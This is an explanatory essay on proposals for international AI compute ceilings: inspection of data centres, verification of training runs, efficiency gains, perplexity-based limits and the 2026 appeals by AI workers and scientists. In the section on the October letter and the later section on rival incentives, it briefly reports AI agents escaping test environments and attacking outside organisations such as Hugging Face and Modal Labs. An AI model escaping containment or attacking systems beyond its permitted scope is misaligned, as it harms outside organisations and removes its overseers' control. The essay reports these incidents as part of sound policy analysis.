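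The proposals also differ in how far states should go to enforce them. Yudkowsky wrote that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike", and he meant this to include data centres in countries that never joined the agreement. A treaty normally binds only the states that accept it, and attacking a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war.

Whether that risk is worth taking depends mostly on how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is without the treaty. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement starts from the claim that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. For a reader who accepts this, even a dangerous threat of force may be the safer course, but someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% would have good reason to support inspections and sanctions and oppose airstrikes on a nuclear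 power.

MIRI's researchers say in the annotations to an earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, that they are not policymakers or experts in international law, and that states would probably spread the provisions over several treaties.

### How states would check a ceiling

Inspectors would begin with a list from each state of every data centre that held more than an agreed number of AI chips, with the number of each kind of chip there. Other states would compare the list with evidence that the declaring state doesn't control, such as satellite pictures of cooling equipment and the sales records of the few companies that make the chips. If a chip registry listed more chips in a country than its declared sites held, the country would have to account for the rest.

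Inspectors would then visit the declared sites and count the chips. They would also need the right to visit other sites at short notice, because a state that wanted to cheat would leave its secret site off the list. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows such challenge inspections, but in its first 25 years no member requested one. A request amounts to a public accusation, and governments may be just as reluctant to make such an accusation over AI.

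Counting chips shows how much training a site could do. To find out how much it did, inspectors would compare the chips' capacity with records of what they ran. Take a declared site with 20,000 H100s over 90 days:

- capacity: 20,000 × 4×10^14 × 7.8×10^6 seconds ≈ 6.2×10^25 operations
- work that the inspectors have confirmed: 6.0×10^25 operations
- unexplained: 2×10^24 operations

This gap is fifty times too small for a forbidden training run under a ceiling of 10^26, but large enough for two under MIRI's ceiling of 10^24. To rule out even one under MIRI's ceiling, the inspectors would have to account for more than 98% of the site's capacity. That would be difficult, because chips constantly wait for data, break down or repeat failed jobs.

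The site's operator keeps the records and could forge them. To detect this, Shavit's 2023 paper on verifying training, which also called for monitoring the chip supply chain, proposes that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model it is working on. Inspectors would pick some snapshots at random, ask the developer for the data and code that led to them, and repeat a small part of the training to see whether the result matched. If a secret run used 1,000 of the 20,000 chips, inspectors who checked 100 chips at random would have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of finding at least one chip from that run.

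A developer could also disguise training as inference. In reinforcement learning, the stage that usually follows a model's initial training on text, the model answers a huge number of questions and learns from the answers that score well. Most of that work is inference, so a log of a model answering questions doesn't prove that it was serving customers. Scher and colleagues therefore set a separate, lower limit for this later stage. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the treaty, Scher (2025) acknowledged that it would be difficult to tell benign AI work from the dangerous kind.

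A lower ceiling leaves a wider margin of safety if everybody obeys it, but it also makes secret sites easier to hide. Reaching 10^26 operations in a month takes about 100,000 H100s and 140 megawatts of electricity, which is very hard to conceal. Reaching 10^24 in the same time takes 1,000 H100s and 1.4 megawatts, and plenty of ordinary factories use that much electricity.

### What a fixed ceiling is worth after two years

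All these checks concern operations, but people fear what a model can do. The two drift apart because developers keep finding better algorithms, cleaner data and other ways to get the same result with less computing. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today becomes much cheaper quite soon:

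| Years from now | Operations for the same result | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 290 days |
| 1 | 1.7×10^25 | 48 days |
| 2 | 2.8×10^24 | 8 days |
| 3 | 4.6×10^23 | 32 hours |

If states set a ceiling of 10^26 operations because they feared the abilities of models trained just above it, a developer could legally reach those abilities once its methods improved slightly, perhaps within days of the signing. With efficiency improving sixfold each year, it would need less than 3% of its allowance to do so two years later. MIRI's ceiling starts a hundred times lower, but sixfold annual gains would make up that difference in about two and a half years.

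Yudkowsky anticipated this in 2023, so he proposed a ceiling that falls over time. To keep pace with sixfold gains, states would have to divide the limit by six every year. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel could revise the limit, and that regulators should be able to act quickly, just as the European Commission can update the thresholds in the EU's AI Act without a full parliamentary vote.

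To help the panel choose a new ceiling, Al Ramiah and colleagues propose giving each new model a broad set of tests. If the best model of one year took 10^26 operations to train, and another model matched its scores the next year with 2×10^25, the panel would cut the ceiling to a fifth of its previous level. They would limit computing rather than test scores, because tests can show that the same ability now takes less computing but can't detect a danger that nobody has thought of. The panel would always be somewhat late, since it could react only after a developer had made and disclosed an improvement. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend a large safety margin, partly because the tests are imprecise.

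A limit that keeps falling would eventually block work that nobody wants to stop. If it started at 10^26 operations and fell sixfold each year, within six years it would drop below 3×10^21, roughly the amount used to train AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The small clusters that MIRI's plan leaves unmonitored would start to matter even sooner. After four years, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 8×10^22, which 16 H100s could perform in about 140 days if the model fitted into their memory. States could exempt biology and other useful fields, but inspectors would then have to judge what each model was for, which a limit based on a simple count of operations was meant to avoid.

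Scher and colleagues propose the more drastic step of restricting the research that produces the gains. Their agreement would prohibit work that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify, and more efficient training does both. The sixfold rate comes from years in which companies spent heavily on experiments with more chips every year, and progress would probably slow if they had to stop. But algorithms are information, which inspectors can't count, and a researcher can work on a better algorithm at home and test it on a few chips. A ban would also intrude on scientific freedom far more than a limit on data centres, and would do nothing about improvements that companies had already made and kept secret.

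### Claude's training compute

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, thinks outsiders have usually overestimated the amount. Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, added that many of the models took far less than 10^26, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology publication 机器之心.

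The 2023 US executive order's reporting threshold of 10^26 would therefore not have applied to most of these models. Aguirre's cap of 10^27 would have allowed them, since they used less than a tenth of that amount. When he published the proposal in early 2025, leading developers seemed likely to reach the cap soon, but they have since made large advances while staying well below it.

In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Some of those plans assume that states can let efficient algorithms spread freely as long as they watch every cluster big enough to exploit them. If leading models need so little compute, backslashN argued, unmonitored clusters may already be big enough, or may soon be. Another user replied that the figure covers most but not all Claude models,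 so the largest may have used more.

The news weakens the case for a high ceiling more than the case for verification. A run of slightly under 10^26 operations still takes 10,000 H100s most of a year, and those chips cost about $300 million. Few organisations could hide a purchase that large. An organisation attempting such a run would also need Anthropic's methods, which took many experiments to develop, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A treaty would cover those experiments if it tracked all large groups of chips, but not if it only counted the operations in each final run.

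### Measuring the model instead

If the number of operations used in training is a poor guide to a model's ability, states or companies could limit a more direct measure of ability. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training.

The model reads a passage and gives every possible next word a probability. Suppose the three words that actually follow had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8:

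- multiplied together: 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64
- average for one word (the cube root): 1/4
- perplexity: 1 ÷ 1/4 = 4

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of the perplexity, which they call the loss.

Perplexity accounts for efficiency gains, which a count of operations ignores. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with a sixth of the compute, the model's perplexity and its position relative to the limit stay the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason but has some doubt that it is exactly the right measure.

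Pachocki has proposed commitments by companies rather than a treaty. As Kaplan describes the plan, each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone. These limits would give developers a reason to do safety work, since it would let them move past each limit, whereas a compute ceiling forbids larger runs regardless of what a developer has learned about safety.

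Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures in reply, but he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so it leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Companies could also game it easily. Finally, the limit would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where it doesn't apply, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do.

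Rival states would also find perplexity harder to verify than chip counts, because an inspector can count chips without seeing a model but can measure perplexity only by running the model or trusting a company that does. Anthropic's figures include three unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. A foreign government that tested only public models would not have known about it. Inspectors would also have to agree on a set of test passages and keep them secret, because a developer that knew the passages could train its model on them to lower its perplexity, or make the model look worse than it is.

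Compute is therefore the more practical measure between states that distrust each other, while perplexity might suit companies that already share information. States could combine the two by using a low compute threshold to decide which developers must open their models to testing, then using the test results to decide which models may be developed further. The tests would have to cover abilities that a model gains in reinforcement learning. Otherwise, Kaplan's objection would apply to them too.

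### Two appeals in 2026

Pachocki and Kaplan had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies published in July. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and senior scientists at Google and Meta also signed it. The signatories wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than anyone's capacity to understand or control it. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and political tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research.

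*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the statement's aim as having the tools ready in case a slowdown ever becomes necessary. The signatories did not ask for a pause, a ceiling or a treaty, and their statement does not mention chips or compute. A registry or a sealed processor might count as one of those tools, but so might Pachocki's loss limits, so the signatures are not evidence of support for chip controls. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also points out that the signatories disagree. In a personal comment beside the statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", which goes further than the text he signed.

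The scientists' letter of 13 October, *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), concerns a narrower danger, AI models that can break into computers. It followed several incidents in which such models had escaped from test environments and attacked outside organisations. The letter had 420 signatories, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among them, as Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) confirms. They made three recommendations:

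1. Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of hacking should immediately adopt much stronger containment, and at first keep these models disconnected from the internet by default.
2. Governments and experts should set up an international body to standardise the best ways of aligning and containing models that do need outside access.
3. Organisations must report containment failures to this body, which would record them and eventually make them public.

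The recommendations describe a body that would write safety standards and keep records, with no power to inspect data centres or punish developers, although the headline of the Reuters article uses the word "enforce". Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter, and Reuters reports his view that the recent incidents were mostly engineering failures. The letter's signatories allow for that view, saying that people can also see the incidents as an irresponsible lapse in ordinary security practice.

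The October letter doesn't mention chips either, and it proposes no limit on training. By signing it, Hinton therefore endorsed containment and incident reports, but not any chip-level measure. According to Constantin, he spoke to the Guardian that day about how dangerous AI might become and how little time people have to adapt. His name is also not on the 2024 paper on regulating compute, the designs for chip licences or the FlexHEG reports. Bengio, by contrast, has separately argued for tracking AI hardware and for research into controls on the chips.

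The letter's first recommendation would even make location checks harder, because chips disconnected from the internet can't answer timed signals.

### Why rivals might refuse, or cheat

The July signatories explained that their companies don't slow down because each company, and each country, is under intense pressure not to do so alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two developers would both be safer if both slowed down. By speeding up, a developer can gain a lead if the other slows down, and avoid falling behind if the other speeds up. Both therefore speed up and end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

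After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Modal Labs, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had paused its own training. He later told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". A company that pauses alone loses time, while its rivals remain free to continue.

A treaty with inspections could reduce the incentive to cheat. If each side can detect within weeks that the other has started a forbidden run, a cheat gains only a few weeks and then loses the benefits of the agreement. But states would keep their chips under a ceiling, so one with 100,000 H100s in monitored data centres could expel the inspectors and perform 10^26 operations within a month. The other states would have to be ready to respond before then.

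The United States and China would also give up different things. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and Chinese companies own a little over 5%. Under a ceiling of 10^24 operations, much of the American advantage would no longer help train better models, since a Chinese company with 1,000 H100s could reach the limit in a month. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would lose its lead and that inspections could leak commercial or military secrets. China might find the terms attractive for the same reasons, unless it believed its own chip industry was about to catch up. American supporters would have to argue that a lead in AI is worth little if the resulting systems can't be controlled, which would persuade only people who already expect that outcome.

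The agreement could also concentrate power, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge a risk of authoritarianism. Inspectors could enter any building that might contain 1,000 chips, and officials could forbid research. Most democracies give hardly anyone such powers. A government could use a search for hidden chips as a pretext to raid a newspaper or a rival company. Judges could require evidence before a search, but an international inspection has to happen quickly to find anything.

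A ceiling would favour the companies that had trained powerful models before it took effect. They could keep selling access to those models, while no newcomer could legally train an equal one until algorithms improved. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* draws on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has a similar imbalance. That treaty recognises five states as nuclear powers because they had tested a weapon before 1967, and other members have long complained about this privilege. A treaty on AI could require the owners of existing models to share access on fair terms, or it could ban the most capable of those models. Either condition would make the leading companies and their governments less willing to agree.
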